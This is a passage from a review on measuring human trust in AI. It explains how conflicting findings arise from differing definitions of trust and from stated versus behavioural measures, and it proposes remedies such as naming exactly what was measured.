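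The effect of a study's date is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion to AI from 2020 on than before, while Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI fell after 2022. The teams also asked different questions, since Zehnle's compared AI with humans and Gillespie's asked about AI alone. If trust in human experts also fell, people could trust AI less than before without becoming more averse to it relative to humans. Use of AI rose as trust fell, so a researcher who equated trust with use would have reported an increase in trust.

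Some conflicts come from differing definitions of the cause, not of trust, so a single definition of trust would not resolve them. In the studies described earlier, knowledge of AI and confidence about using it had different effects, and so did the two kinds of "warmth".

For some questions, though, most of the conflict comes from studies measuring trust in different ways. Explanations, for example, fairly consistently raise stated trust a little, but their effects on reliance vary. Treating both as measures of trust makes the findings look more contradictory than they are.

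Differing measures explain some conflicts well, especially where one team asks people about an adviser and another observes what people do with its advice. They do not explain why Dietvorst's and Logg's participants behaved differently. The broad type of measure also accounts for little of the variation in the consumer research that Zehnle and colleagues pooled.

A single large experiment could test whether differing definitions explain the conflicting results better than comparisons between existing studies can. Researchers could randomly vary the human alternative, the name for the AI and whether participants see it make errors. They could also give every participant several measures of trust and reliance, then calculate how much each factor and the choice of measure change the result. If the choice of measure reversed the result while the other factors hardly changed it, the explanation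 based on definitions would look much stronger.

### Possible remedies

A shared definition would make studies easier to compare, and the obvious candidates are those by Mayer and colleagues and by Lee and See. But as the four cases discussed earlier show, a definition that suits a pilot using an autopilot can be a poor fit for a benefits claimant. Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they could still measure trust in incompatible ways, as the review by Vereschak and colleagues suggests they already do.

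Bach and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on choosing the definition of trust that best fits the context instead of comparing definitions. Researchers could then ask loan applicants about fairness and radiologists about accuracy. But anyone comparing the two studies would again have to work out whether a difference came from the people or from the definition. Researchers could also choose the definition that gives the most striking result, unless they had to commit to one before collecting data.

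Researchers could drop the term "trust" and study reliance, which they can observe. This would avoid arguments about attitudes and suit many experiments on advice. But a record of reliance does not show why people relied on a system, and the reason affects what to do next. Evidence that a diagnostic aid is accurate may help if doctors ignore it because they think it inaccurate, but probably won't if they ignore it because they suspect the hospital's motives.

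Reliance is also of little use for studying decision subjects, who often make no choice that researchers could observe. Measuring only reliance would not end the disagreements either, because Merkle found opposite results for choosing ChatGPT as an adviser and following its advice, which are both forms of reliance.

The least demanding step for researchers is to **name exactly what they measured**. Vereschak and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers state their definition of trust and distinguish it from related concepts such as reliance. In its slides, for example, the Ontario regulator concludes that Canadians "are trusting of" AI recommendations from the finding that people followed AI and human suggestions about equally closely. "Canadians followed both about equally" would be more accurate, because people can follow advice without trusting its source, and a non-significant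 difference does not prove that no difference exists.

The objection to precise names is that researchers may coin several for the same measure. If one team writes about "advice adherence" and another about "recommendation uptake", readers may wrongly assume that they measured different things, an error called the jangle fallacy. A reviewer searching databases for "trust" might also miss both papers. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by keeping "trust" as a keyword and naming what they measured from a short shared list, such as stated preference, rated credibility, choice of adviser and weight of advice.

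Precise names for measures would let a reviewer compare weight of advice in one study with weight of advice in another, and see at once when two papers that seem to disagree address different questions. Researchers would still have to test whether a questionnaire measures what it is named for.
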